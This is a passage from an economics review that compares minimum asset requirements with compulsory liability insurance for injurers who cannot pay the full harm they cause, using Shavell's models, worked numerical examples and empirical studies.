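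Suppose the same person could be liable for $1,000,000 and has $500,000 of coverage. An accident would take everything they own with or without the policy, so the coverage protects none of their money and ordinary moral hazard does not arise. But if the policy costs $30,000, they have $170,000 to lose instead of $200,000, so the same precaution is worth $1,700 to them instead of $2,000. Shavell, who gives these examples, calls this effect premium-related moral hazard. He notes that Rohan Pitchford described essentially the same effect in 1995 for firms that pay interest to a lender.

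In general, an insured person who causes an accident loses

min(y − π, h − c),

the smaller of their remaining assets and the uninsured part of the harm. Without insurance they would lose min(y, h). The premium reduces the first term and the coverage reduces the second, so insurance always leaves the person with less to lose and leads them to take less care.

The form of the legal requirement determines which effect applies. If assets count towards the requirement and the requirement is no higher than the harm, a person who buys the minimum coverage still loses all their remaining assets if they cause an accident. The only moral hazard then comes from paying the premium, and it is mild when accidents are rare, because the premium is small compared with the coverage. But if everyone must buy coverage for the full harm regardless of their assets, nobody has anything to lose from an accident.

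### What the insured person pays

Buyers again choose the smallest policy that meets the requirement, because a larger policy costs more and protects none of their own assets. Shavell proved this in the working paper by showing that a larger policy must cost more. Suppose an insurer charged the same premium for a small policy and a large one. Buyers would have the same assets left under either, so they would take the same care. The insurer would pay out less on the small policy and make a profit, and competition would push down the price of the small policy.

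The buyer's expected cost is still x + p(x)z, as when the insurer observes care. But more care no longer lowers the premium, so the buyer treats the premium as fixed and chooses x to minimize only x + p(x)(y − π). Buyers therefore pay for the expected harm up to z, but they take less care than they would with no insurance.

In the running example, a person with assets of 20 who faces a requirement of 100 pays a premium of 14.12 and has 5.88 left. Care would save them only 0.29 (5% of 5.88) but costs 2.49, so they take none. Their expected cost is 15, which is also what a careless entrant costs society. It would be 12.49 if they could prove to the insurer that they were careful.

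The insurance requirement therefore still improves the decision whether to enter. It raises the gain above which this person enters from 3 to 15, which is the right threshold for someone who will be careless.

When insurers observed care, a requirement was justified if the average gain was below the expected harm without care, E(g) < p(0)h. That condition no longer guarantees that a requirement is desirable, because insurance now makes people less careful. Raising the requirement from zero still keeps out people who own nothing, but those who own a little now buy insurance and take less care.

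A requirement above the harm is never best. It adds ordinary moral hazard, because the policy begins to protect the buyer's own assets. Suppose the harm is 100. Under a requirement of 100, a person with assets of 60 would have 55.56 left to lose and would take care. Under a requirement of 120, they would need coverage of about 71 and would pay only about 29 of the harm themselves, so they would stop taking care.

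### Neither remedy always wins

Proposition 5 of Shavell's 2005 article shows that the best insurance requirement is no longer always better than the best asset requirement when insurers cannot observe care. Insurance still makes people pay for more of the expected harm before they enter the activity, but it also makes them less careful, and either effect can be larger. Shavell proves this with two examples, one in which the insurance requirement is better and one in which the asset requirement is better.

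#### An example in which insurance wins

Suppose an activity carries a 10% chance of an accident that causes harm of 100, and precautions cannot change that chance, so insurance cannot affect care. Two thirds of people would gain 5 from the activity and one third would gain 15. The expected harm is 10, so only those who would gain 15 should take part.

An uninsured person with assets y has an expected cost of 0.1y. When assets are below 50, this is less than 5, so everyone enters. The average gain is 8.33, so each group with assets below 50 loses 1.67 per head. In groups with assets of 50 or more, only the people who gain 15 enter, and welfare is (15 − 10)/3 = 1.67 per head. The best asset requirement is therefore 50.

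An insurance requirement of 100 gives everyone an expected cost of 10, so people who would gain 5 from the activity do not take part, whatever their assets. Anyone with assets of at least 10 can pay the premium.

| Assets | No requirement | Asset requirement of 50 | Insurance requirement of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | −1.67 | 0 | 0 |
| From 10 to 50 | −1.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 50 or more | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

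Insurance does better than the asset requirement because it admits people with assets between 10 and 50 who gain 15. An insurance requirement just above 50 would do better still, because it would keep out those who gain 5, and its premium of about 5 would also admit people with assets between 5 and 10. Shavell shows that insurance is still better if care has a small effect on the probability of an accident.

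#### An example in which the asset requirement wins

The second example uses the care technology of the running example. The population is divided equally among four groups, which combine assets of 20 or 50 with a gain from entry of 5 or 13. A careful entrant costs society 12.49 and a careless one costs 15. Ideally, everyone who gains 13 would enter and take care, and everyone who gains 5 would stay out.

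| Rule | People with assets of 20 | People with assets of 50 | Welfare per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset requirement of 50 | Excluded: 0 | Careful, enter if they gain 13: +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Insurance requirement of 20 | Careless, all enter: −3.00 | Careful, enter if they gain 13: +0.13 | −2.87 |
| Insurance requirement of 50 | Careless, enter if they gain 13: −0.50 | Careful, enter if they gain 13: +0.13 | −0.37 |
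| Insurance requirement of 70 | Careless, enter if they gain 13: −0.50 | Careless, enter if they gain 13: −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Insurance requirement above 86.67 | Nobody enters: 0 | Nobody enters: 0 | 0 |

Under the asset requirement, people with assets of 50 save 2.50 by taking care, just more than the 2.49 it costs. Their expected cost is 7.49, so only those who gain 13 enter. Each adds 0.51 to welfare (13 − 12.49). They make up a quarter of the population, so total welfare is 0.13.

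An insurance requirement of 20 has no effect, because everyone already owns that much. People with 20 take no care and have an expected cost of 3, so all of them enter. Each person who gains 5 causes a net social loss of 10, and each person who gains 13 causes a net social loss of 2. Each group is a quarter of the population, so the total loss is 3. People with 50 contribute a net gain of 0.13, which brings the total to −2.87.

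A requirement of 50 makes people with assets of 20 buy insurance, which raises their expected cost to 7.50 (15% of 50). Those of them who would gain 5 now stay out, but those who would gain 13 still enter, and each causes society a net loss of 2, or 0.50 per head of the population. People with assets of 50 need no insurance and behave as before, so the total is −0.37.

When the requirement is 70, the people with assets of 50 must also insure. Even at the price for careful customers, they pay a premium of 2.22 and have 47.78 left. Taking care would then save them 2.39, which is less than it costs, so they stop. Everyone has an expected cost of 10.50 (15% of 70). In both halves of the population, the people who gain 13 from the activity therefore take part, and each causes society a net loss of 2, for a total of −1.00.

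If the requirement is above 86.67, a careless entrant's expected cost is more than 13, so nobody enters and welfare is zero. A requirement high enough to keep out people with assets of 20 also keeps out people with assets of 50, who would have been careful if they had not had to insure.

No other insurance requirement raises welfare above zero. Welfare is −2.87 for requirements up to about 33, −0.37 for those between about 33 and about 52, and −1.00 for those between about 52 and 86.67.

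This example depends on a narrow choice of numbers. People with assets of 50 are only just willing to take care, so any premium above 0.20 makes them careless. The gain of 13 is more than a careful entrant costs society but less than a careless one does, so people with assets of 20 should enter only if they take care, which they never do. If the higher gain were 16 instead of 13, an insurance requirement of 50 would produce 1.13 per head and the asset requirement only 0.88, because people with assets of 20 who gained 16 would be worth admitting even though they were careless.

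#### Requiring assets and coverage to equal the whole harm

Shavell notes in Remark 2 that requiring assets plus coverage to equal the harm can also do better or worse than the best asset requirement. It does better in the example where care has no effect, and worse when the activity is so valuable that nearly everyone should take part, because the best asset requirement is then zero.

Suppose gains in the running example ranged from 20 to 40, with assets spread evenly from 0 to 100. Everyone should enter, and without a requirement everyone would. Requiring insurance up to 100 would keep out people who could not pay the premium and make some of the others careless, without improving anyone's decision to enter. Welfare would fall from 16.26 to 13.88 per person.

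Most of that loss comes from people who cannot afford the premium. A firm that can borrow may avoid this problem, but it would still take less care once insured. Shavell therefore concludes that an asset requirement may be the better remedy for firms too when insurers cannot observe care.

### The running example with care unseen

In the running example, gains are spread evenly from 0 to 20, and the best asset requirement, m*, is 49.8. An insurance requirement of 100 divides people into three groups when insurers cannot observe care.

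People with full coverage would be careless, so the premium is 15 and anyone with assets below 15 cannot enter. Those with assets between 10 and 15 could enter if the insurer could observe their care.

People with assets from 15 to 54.8 can enter but take no care. They enter only if they gain more than 15. A quarter of them enter, which yields 0.625 per head.

People with more than 54.8 still take care, even though the insurer cannot see it, because they have enough of their own money at stake. The careful premium for someone with assets y is (100 − y)/9, and they take care if it leaves them with at least 49.8:

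y − (100 − y)/9 ≥ 49.8, which gives y ≥ 54.8.

For example, a person with assets of 60 has 55.56 left after paying the careful premium. Care then saves them 2.78, which is more than it costs, so they take it. A person with assets of 52 would have only 46.67 left, and care would save them 2.33, which is less than it costs.

Between 54.8 and 57.3, either premium can be an equilibrium. People who pay the lower premium, set for careful people, have enough left to make care worthwhile, while people who pay the higher premium, set for careless people, do not. The figures here assume that competition leads insurers to charge the lower premium.

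| Assets | Asset requirement of 49.8 | Insurance requirement of 100, care unseen | Insurance requirement of 100, care observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.625 | 1.41 |
| 52 | 0.83 | 0.625 | 1.41 |
| 60 | 1.01 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 80 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Average, assets spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1.27 |

The insurance requirement still does better on average than the asset requirement, but its advantage shrinks by more than half when the insurer cannot observe care. Lowering the requirement to its best level, about 97, would add almost nothing.

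Welfare is lower than under m* only for people with assets between 49.8 and 54.8, who would have taken care with their own money at stake but stop because of the premium. People with less than 49.8 would have been careless anyway, so insurance does not reduce their care. In Shavell's general model, where care varies smoothly, everyone who buys insurance becomes at least slightly less careful, so the welfare loss is spread over more people.

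The totals don't show some transfers. People with assets of 20 who gain more than 15 benefit from the insurance requirement, because m* would have excluded them. People with assets of 60 would prefer the asset requirement, under which their expected cost is 8.49 instead of 12.49. The improvement in that group goes to their victims, who now receive full compensation.

The insurance requirement also allows more accidents than the asset requirement m* does. Out of every 100 people in this population, about 8.6 would cause an accident with no requirement, 2.5 under m* and 3.2 under the insurance requirement. Welfare is higher with insurance despite the extra accidents, which come partly from careless people whose gains outweigh the harm they risk.

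### Fixed coverage and bans on insurance

These results depend on letting people count their assets towards the requirement. Suppose instead that everyone had to buy coverage of 100, however much they owned. Nobody would have any reason to take care, so even people who could pay for the whole harm themselves would become careless. Everyone would pay a premium of 15, and average welfare would be 0.53, below the 0.60 from the best asset requirement.

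Shavell reached the same conclusion about care in his 1986 article, which assumed that compulsory insurance would cover the whole harm. His example was an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of coverage for a nuclear plant. The utility might decide against more frequent safety inspections because they would not affect its premium or its coverage. Without the policy, it would have $200 million at risk and might pay for them. If it had to insure only the part of the harm it could not pay itself, and the chance of an accident were 1%, the premium would be about $8 million and the utility would still have about $192 million to lose.

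People who buy insurance voluntarily can avoid some of this problem by leaving part of the loss uncovered. In an example from Shavell's 2000 article, a $1,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $100,000 liability from 10% to 7%. Someone with full coverage would not take the precaution and would pay a premium of $10,000. Someone with $60,000 of coverage would take it, because they would still have $40,000 at stake and the precaution would save them $1,200 on average. Their premium would be $4,200. A fairly risk-averse person with $150,000 prefers the partial policy, but a law requiring full coverage would forbid it.

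Faure observes that compulsory insurance laws often set the required coverage equal to the whole liability and do not allow deductibles, the part of each claim that customers pay themselves. The insurer can then control moral hazard only by monitoring its customers, which it cannot do here. Shavell adds that insurers can restore some incentive to take care by raising premiums after a claim. This works less well for accidents so large and rare that few customers ever make a second claim.

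Requiring everyone to buy a lower fixed amount of coverage would avoid part of the problem. In the running example, required coverage of 50 would produce average welfare of 0.70, because people with enough assets would still have to pay half the harm themselves. This is better than the best asset requirement but worse than the 0.89 from letting people count their assets.

The state could also forbid liability insurance. Faure reads Shavell as saying that a ban is the only sensible intervention in the insurance market when insurers cannot control moral hazard. Shavell himself was more cautious. A ban has no effect on risk-neutral people who cannot pay for the harm, because they would not buy insurance anyway. It could make risk-averse people more careful, but it would also expose them to more risk and might discourage worthwhile activity.

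Mattias Polborn argued in 1998 that a ban on liability insurance could never be desirable. In his model an accident can cause only one level of harm, so a judgment-proof person who buys insurance always buys enough to compensate the victim fully. Shavell replies that Polborn's result depends on this assumption. When harm can vary, a person may buy enough coverage for small accidents but not for large ones. For example, someone with $20,000 might buy $25,000 of coverage against liabilities of up to $100,000. They would then take less care, and the victims of the largest accidents would still not receive full compensation.

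### What decides the comparison

Whether insurance is better than an asset requirement depends mainly on how much care matters and how many people with few assets ought to take part even if they are careless. The table varies both, with assets spread evenly from 0 to 100. In the last two rows, care costs 9.96 and cuts the probability of an accident from 30% to 10%. A careless entrant then costs society 10.04 more than a careful one, compared with 2.51 in the running example. Uninsured people still take care once their assets reach 49.8.

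| Effect of care on probability | Highest gain | People who gain more than a careless entrant costs | Best asset requirement | Insurance requirement of 100 | Advantage of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% to 10% | 20 | 25% | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| 15% to 10% | 15 | None | 0.035 | 0.095 | 0.06 |
| 30% to 10% | 40 | 25% | 2.47 | 2.58 | 0.11 |
| 30% to 10% | 30 | None | 0.77 | 0.76 | −0.01 |

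The advantage of insurance over an asset requirement shrinks when care matters more, because each person who becomes careless because of the premium does more damage. It also shrinks when no careless entrant is worth admitting, since letting in people with few assets then brings no benefit. The asset requirement is better only when both conditions hold, and adjusting the level of required insurance does not change that result.

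Its margin in the last row is small because assets are evenly spread, so only about 5% of people have assets between 49.8 and 54.8. Most people with more than 54.8 stay careful and make better decisions about whether to enter. The margin would be larger if more people owned just enough to take care without insurance, as half the population does in Shavell's second example.

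## Models with different assumptions about care, harm and capital

The comparisons so far assume that care makes accidents less likely but does not change how much harm they cause. They also treat care as effort instead of spending, fix each injurer's assets in advance and assume that the victims are strangers. Economists have relaxed each of these assumptions, and some of the changes affect which remedy is better.

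### Care that limits the harm

Some precautions, such as lifeboats, reduce the harm an accident does but not the chance that it happens. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, showed that injurers treat this kind of care as all or nothing. When the harm exceeds an injurer's assets, reducing it slightly saves the injurer nothing, because an accident takes everything they own either way. Injurers therefore either take the best level of care and pay for any harm in full, or take no care and lose all their assets if there is an accident.

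Suppose an accident has a 10% chance of happening whatever anyone does. It causes harm of 100, or 50 if the injurer has spent 2 on care. Care is worthwhile because it reduces expected harm by 5. A careful injurer who can pay the full 50 has an expected cost of 7. A careless injurer who can't pay the full 100 expects to lose 10% of their assets, which is less than 7 if they own less than 70. Someone with 60 therefore takes no care, even though they could pay for all the harm they would cause if they were careful. In general, the threshold is h(x*) + x*/p, where x* is the best amount to spend on care, h(x*) is the harm that remains, and p is the probability of an accident. Here it is 50 + 2/0.1, or 70.

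Kim and Koh applied Shavell's comparison to accidents of this kind. In Shavell's model, the best asset requirement is below the harm because people who can pay for almost all the harm behave almost as well as they should. In Kim and Koh's case, someone with assets of 69 is just as careless as someone who owns nothing, and each costs society 10 if they enter. With gains spread evenly from zero, the best asset requirement is as follows.

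| Highest gain | Best asset requirement m* |
|---|---|
| 20 or more | 0 |
| 16 | 40 |
| 14 | 60 |
| 13 or less | 70 |

When the highest gain is 14, the requirement of 60 exceeds the harm of 50 that a careful person would cause. Kim and Koh present this as a departure from Shavell. If careful injurers cause an estimated $1 million of harm, the best requirement may be more than $1 million. But it never exceeds the threshold, which is always below the harm that careless injurers cause (100 in the example). The two results therefore conflict only if "the harm" means what remains after proper care. A more important difference is that Shavell's best requirement always admits some people who could not pay in full, while Kim and Koh's may exclude everyone who would be careless.

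### Whether insurance still does better

Kim and Koh also found that whenever some asset requirement is desirable, letting people meet it with insurance raises welfare. With an insurance requirement of 70, everyone who could pay the premium would act as if they owned 70, and so would take care.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article about insuring the developers of advanced AI, suggests as a general lesson from these models that asset requirements might be better where injurers have more control over the probability of an accident, and insurance where they have more control over its size.

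However, Kim and Koh's result depends on how the policy pays. They rule out moral hazard because care cannot change the probability of a claim, but care does change its size. In their proof, the insured person receives the full coverage amount after any accident and keeps what is left after paying the victims. Someone with coverage of 60 who caused 50 of harm would be 10 better off. Ordinary liability insurance pays only the actual loss. Kim and Koh do not analyze that case, but it is easy to work out in the example.

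Suppose the law requires 70 and the insurer cannot observe care. A person with assets of 16 pays a premium of 6 for coverage of 60 and has 10 left. If they are careless, an accident causes harm of 100 and they lose their remaining 10. If they are careful, it causes harm of 50, which the insurer pays in full. Since the chance of an accident is 10%, care saves them an expected 1 but costs 2, so they take none. If they could also keep the unused coverage of 10, care would save them 2, just enough to cover its cost.

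People with assets of at least 25 need coverage of 50 or less. The insurer then pays the same amount whether or not they are careful, so they get the whole benefit of reducing the harm and still take care. People with assets between 7 and 25 can pay the premium but do not take care.

The next table gives welfare per head when gains are spread evenly from 0 to 12, assuming as before that competition leads insurers to charge the lower premium where two are possible.

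| Assets | Asset requirement of 70 | Insurance of 70, unused coverage kept | Insurance of 70, actual loss only | Insurance of 100, actual loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.04 | −0.21 | 0.17 |
| 40 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 80 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| Average, assets spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

With ordinary policies, an insurance requirement of 70 can do worse than the asset requirement. If half the population had assets of 16 and half had 80, welfare would be 0.42 with insurance and 0.52 with the asset requirement. Raising the insurance requirement to 100 increases welfare to 0.60, because careless people then face an expected cost of 10, equal to what they cost society, and so enter only when they should.

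So insurance still has an advantage in this example, but a smaller one, and the best requirement can be above the threshold, which is impossible in Kim and Koh's analysis. Insurance reduces care only a little because the people who are careless when insured would have been careless anyway. The ranking is less certain if care can take any value. Someone with coverage of 60 then has no reason to reduce the harm below 60, even if they would have done so with their own money at stake.

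The lesson in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* seems too simple, because whether insurers can observe care matters at least as much as what the care does. Shavell found that insurance is always better when insurers observe care, even though care in his model affects only the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh reached a similar result by assuming that there is no moral hazard. In the example, an insurer that could observe precautions would charge the person with assets of 16 a premium of 5 instead of 6 for being careful, which would restore the incentive to take care.

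### Harm of uncertain size

The size of the harm may vary by chance even when care does not affect it. In the running example, every accident causes harm of 100, and care is worth its cost of 2.49 to anyone with assets of at least 49.8. Suppose instead that half of accidents cause harm of 10 and half cause 190. The average harm is still 100, but an injurer with assets of 50 now pays either 10 or 50 per accident, an average of 30. Care would reduce their expected payment by 1.50, which is less than it costs, so they take none. Care is now worthwhile only for people with assets of at least 89.6.

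The premium for full coverage depends on the average harm, so a careful person still pays 10, even though the policy must now cover losses of up to 190. An asset requirement strict enough to ensure care, however, would have to exclude many more people. Uncertainty about the size of the harm therefore strengthens the case for insurance when insurers observe care.

If insurers cannot observe care, the uncertainty also increases moral hazard. An uninsured person with assets of 100 would take care, because it saves them 2.75. Under an insurance requirement of 190, they would need coverage of about 95, which would pay for small accidents in full and leave them about 95 to lose in a large one. Care would then save them at most 2.37, so they would stop taking it. Both ordinary and premium-related moral hazard contribute to this change.

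Shavell observes that earlier work on compulsory insurance, including Polborn's *Mandatory insurance and the judgment-proof problem* (1998), did not fully analyze the moral hazard that arises when insurers cannot observe care. That work also did not compare compulsory insurance with asset requirements.

### Care that costs money

Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered precautions that cost money, such as the crossing gates a railroad installs. Every dollar an injurer spends on care is a dollar that victims cannot collect later. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, give a simple version of the model, in which an injurer who cannot pay in full minimizes

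x + p(x)(y − x).

An extra dollar of care costs this injurer only 1 − p(x) dollars, because they would have lost the dollar anyway with probability p(x). In the running example, care that costs 2.49 effectively costs 2.24, so injurers take it once their assets reach 44.8 instead of 49.8.

The discount can also lead people to take too much care. Suppose a precaution costs 11 and cuts the chance of an accident from 50% to 40%, where the harm is 100. It prevents only 10 of expected harm, so nobody should buy it. A person with assets of 100 expects to pay 50 without the precaution. If they buy it, they spend 11 and face a 40% chance of losing the remaining 89, for an expected total of 46.6, so they buy it and gain 3.4. Victims, who would otherwise have received full compensation, lose 4.4. Everyone with assets between 66 and 108.5 buys the precaution, and richer people do not. Beard therefore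 concluded that neither injurers' care nor victims' welfare always rises with injurers' wealth.

This weakens the case for using wealth to decide who may take part, since someone with 105 now behaves worse than someone with 60. The effect is much smaller when accidents are rare, because an injurer would pay at most the benefit of a precaution divided by 1 − p, where p is the remaining chance of an accident. For a precaution worth 10 to society, that limit is 16.67 if p is 40%, but only 10.04 if p is 0.4%. Shavell cites the rarity of accidents to justify treating care as effort in his own model.

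Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, conclude that injurers can take excessive care even when accidents are very unlikely. Part of their argument concerns a different effect, which does not depend on care costing money. An injurer who can take one precaution to prevent accidents and another to limit the harm may take too much of the first and none of the second.

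For example, a shipowner's tanker might have a 20% chance of a collision that spills oil. A closer radar watch would reduce the chance to 15%, and training the crew in spill control would reduce the harm from 120 to 50.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm | Cost to society | Cost to an owner with assets of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Radar watch | 3 | 18 | 21 | 15 |
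| Spill drills | 8 | 10 | 18 | 18 |
| Both | 11 | 7.5 | 18.5 | 18.5 |

Society is best off with the drills alone, but the owner chooses the radar watch alone because they can lose no more than 80 in an uncontrolled spill and the watch makes that loss less likely. They could have paid for a controlled spill in full. If collisions were a hundred times rarer and the harm and assets a hundred times larger, every figure in the table would be the same, so this problem does not shrink as accidents become less likely.

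It also makes accident counts misleading. This owner has fewer collisions than one who follows the best policy, but each spill does more than twice as much damage. If an insurer could see both precautions, an insurance requirement of 120 would lead the owner to choose the drills. An asset requirement would have to reach 100 to do the same.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also show that injurers never take too much care when care only reduces the size of the harm, because such care saves them nothing as long as the harm exceeds their assets.

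Economists disagree about which liability rule leads to more care when precautions cost money. MacMinn (2002) finds in *On the Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability does, the reverse of the usual result. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence leads to the best level of care over a wider range of asset levels. Both findings can be right, because strict liability sometimes leads to more care than is worthwhile.

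Miceli and Segerson also include the cost of going to court. If a lawsuit costs each side 5, nobody will sue an injurer with assets of 10 or less, so that injurer takes no care. An injurer with 12 can avoid lawsuits by spending 2 on care, which leaves 10. Compulsory insurance would largely prevent injurers from avoiding lawsuits this way, because victims could still claim against the policy.

### Firms that can raise or shield capital

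In Shavell's model, an asset requirement changes only who takes part in the activity. For companies, a requirement can also increase the assets they hold, because their owners can often meet it by putting in more money.

Suppose someone with 60 puts only 20 of it into a company, and limited liability protects the rest. In the running example, a company with 20 takes no care. An asset requirement of 50 would lead the owner to put in another 30. The company would then have enough at stake to take care, but the extra capital would be tied up.

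An insurance requirement can have the same effect even if the insurer cannot see precautions, because the insurer can see the company's assets. With a requirement of 100, a company with assets of 20 pays a premium of 14.12 and has an expected cost of 15. If the owner puts in all 60, the insurer knows that the company will be careful and charges only 4.44, and the expected cost, including care, falls to 12.49. The owner will therefore add the capital if tying up another 40 costs less than 2.51.

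Pitchford (1995), in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*, found a close connection between the two remedies in a model of a firm, its lender and a potential victim. A lender that must pay for the firm's accidents is in much the same position as an insurer. It charges more interest to cover the risk, which leaves the firm with less to lose in an accident, so making lenders liable can cause more accidents. The most efficient policies in the model are either partial lender liability or an equivalent minimum on the owner's equity.

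According to Shavell, lender liability in Pitchford's model is equivalent to a minimum asset requirement because it helps only by getting owners to invest more capital, which the state can require directly. The equivalence therefore leaves out another benefit of insurance, discouraging people who would gain too little from the activity to justify its risks.

Other economists questioned how general the harmful effect of lender liability is. According to Che and Spier's *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (2005), Lewis and Sappington gave lenders more ways to control the firm and found that lenders' deep pockets often help, and Balkenborg showed that Pitchford's results may not hold when lenders have bargaining power. Pitchford (2001), in a reply with the same title as the original article, accepted that both factors weaken the effect.

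If injurers can raise capital, the best asset requirement is higher, because it stops fewer worthwhile activities. Shavell still expects the best requirement to be less than the harm, since raising capital is costly. If raising capital cost nothing, the state could require everyone to hold enough to pay in full.

Firms also have more to lose if victims can collect their profits, because a firm with assets y and gain g then has y + g at stake instead of y. In the running example, a company with assets of 40 and a gain of 15 would take care, but an asset requirement of 49.8 would exclude it if the regulator ignored its expected earnings.

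Firms can also put assets out of victims' reach. New York City had 41% more taxi and livery accidents in the 1990s, and many victims could not collect the damages courts awarded them. Che and Spier describe how taxi owners borrowed against their medallions, the licenses to operate a cab, which were worth about $275,000 each. When a victim tried to seize a medallion, lenders often had first claim on nearly all its value. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with only two or three medallions each.

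Che and Spier's example is an entrepreneur who borrows $300 to buy a medallion that will bring in another $200. There is a 10% chance of an accident that causes $1,000 of harm. The outcome depends on who has first claim on the assets:

- If the lender comes first, it takes the $300 medallion after an accident and victims get the $200. The loan is safe, so the lender charges no interest in this example. The entrepreneur keeps $200 if there is no accident, which is worth $180 on average.
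- If victims come first, they take all $500 and the lender gets nothing. The lender therefore asks for about $333 in repayment. The entrepreneur keeps only $167 if there is no accident, or $150 on average.

Giving victims priority over lenders pays victims more but leaves the entrepreneur with less to lose, and so less reason to be careful. An insurance premium has the same effect. But if lenders always come first, the entrepreneur can borrow against the full $500, take the cash out of the company and have nothing at stake. Che and Spier propose giving lenders priority up to a fixed limit and putting victims ahead of any further borrowing.

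An asset requirement therefore does little if it counts assets that a firm has already pledged to lenders. Insurance coverage is harder to shield this way, because the insurer owes money only when there is a claim. New York's taxis carried insurance, but most had only minimal coverage, and the mayor's proposed reforms included higher insurance requirements.

Asset requirements can also affect which technology firms use. Jacob (2021), in *The (Mixed) Effects of Minimum Asset Requirements*, studies a firm that can adopt a new, cheaper production method. Raising the firm's required assets can lead it to make a worse choice for society, even if it can meet the requirement.

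Economists seem to have done little since 2019 to compare the two remedies. The economics index IDEAS lists works that cite Shavell's 2005 article, *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance as Solutions*. Of those published after Kim and Koh's, only Jacob's mentions asset requirements in its title, and it is about those requirements rather than the choice between them and insurance. The list is incomplete, so it may miss other comparisons.

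### Competing firms and their customers

In *Minimum Asset Requirements*, an earlier version of his analysis, Shavell (2002) studies firms that sell a product in a competitive market. If the product harms strangers, firms that cannot pay for the harm have artificially low costs, so they charge too little and the industry produces too much.

An asset requirement removes the firms with the fewest assets, which raises the price and leads the remaining firms to produce more. Some of those firms also cannot pay for all the harm they cause, so their extra output offsets part of the benefit. Shavell's condition therefore guarantees that a requirement is desirable only if the poorest firms' cost to society exceeds the value of their product by a large enough margin. As in the model with individuals, the best requirement is below the harm.

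The conclusion changes when the victims are the firm's own customers and can see both how risky its product is and how much the firm owns. In the running example, a firm with assets of 20 leaves its customers to bear up to 80 of any harm. They will pay 12 less for its product if it is careless and 8 less if it is careful. Care therefore raises the price by 4 and reduces the firm's expected liability by 1. The total gain of 5 equals the expected harm that care prevents. The firm takes care without any financial requirement, and customers buy only if the product is worth its full cost, so a requirement would only keep out firms that should be in business.

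If customers can see a firm's assets but not its precautions, the firm gets no higher price for being careful, so it takes too little care. Customers can still work out from its assets how careful it will be, so they will pay 12 less for the product of a firm with assets of 20 and buy it only if it is worth the risk. Shavell concludes that an asset requirement is still undesirable, because every sale it prevents would have been worthwhile.

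The firm would also have a reason to buy insurance voluntarily if its insurer could observe care and its customers could see the policy. With full coverage, it would spend 12.49 on care and the premium, which is less than the 15 it loses without insurance through the lower price and its own liability. Injurers who harm strangers have no such reason, because strangers do not pay them more for being insured.

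Customers often don't know how much a firm owns, but Shavell argues that firms will tell them. If no firm disclosed its assets, customers would pay a price that reflected the average firm's assets. The richest firms would then gain by proving that they could pay for any harm, for example with an accountant's certificate. The average among the remaining firms would fall, so the next richest would disclose too, and so on until almost every firm had disclosed.

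An asset requirement might help if firms could not prove what they owned. Shavell imagines two firms with no assets, whose products each have a 50% chance of causing harm of 100, and two rich firms that can make the product completely safe at a total cost of 15. Customers value the product at 20, but if they cannot tell the firms apart, they face an average expected loss of 25 and buy nothing. An asset requirement would exclude the dangerous firms and let the rich ones sell at a price between 15 and 20. But a state would have to know what each firm owned to enforce the requirement, so it could publish that information instead.

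These results assume that customers understand the risks and can infer how a firm's assets will affect its behavior. They do not apply to harm that a product does to other people. Neither the buyer nor the seller bears any of that harm beyond what the seller can pay, so the price gives the seller no reason to prevent the excess.

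## Studies of injurers with limited assets

In the models, injurers with few assets take too little care, and a financial requirement drives some of them out of the market. Both claims are hard to check because outsiders rarely see how careful a firm is, and small firms differ from large ones in many ways besides their assets. Some evidence comes from counts of small firms in dangerous industries and from laboratory experiments. The most informative evidence about requirements comes from Texas, which in 2002 began requiring every oil and gas producer to post financial security or stop operating.

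### Small firms in dangerous industries

A company can shield most of its assets by moving its most dangerous work into a small separate corporation. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, argued that companies have the strongest incentive to do this when a hazard is large and slow to appear, such as a workplace exposure that causes disease many years later. The company avoids larger damages, and the delay gives it time to close the small corporation before anyone sues.

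Ringleb and Wiggins tested this with a regression analysis of small-firm entry into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. If companies were shedding dangerous work, small corporations should have entered risky sectors at a different rate after liability rules changed in the early 1970s. They linked the new rules to substantial changes in that rate and concluded that the practice may be a significant problem.

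The study infers a motive from the timing, but other things changed in the same period. The United States introduced many health, safety and environmental regulations from the 1970s. If those rules burdened large firms more, they could also have moved dangerous work to small ones, as could a general trend towards subcontracting. A count of new firms also doesn't show that they caused more harm than the large companies would have.

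*Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin 2002) compared unintended releases of pollution across states that made polluters strictly liable at different times. It found that strict liability reduced the number and severity of releases, after accounting for the possibility that releases also affect which states adopt it. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. This supports the idea that risky activity concentrates in firms with few assets more than the idea that stricter liability creates many more such firms.

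### Experiments with limited wealth

In a laboratory, researchers can observe care and set how much each person stands to lose. *Relative Performance of Liability Rules* (Angelova, Armantier and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 180 students in Jena, Germany, made decisions for a firm that might harm another student. The firm started with 40 units of money. In each round it faced a 5% chance of an accident, which it could cut to 1% by spending 1 unit. An accident cost the victim 30 units in some sessions, which the firm could repay, and 50 in others, which it could not fully repay.

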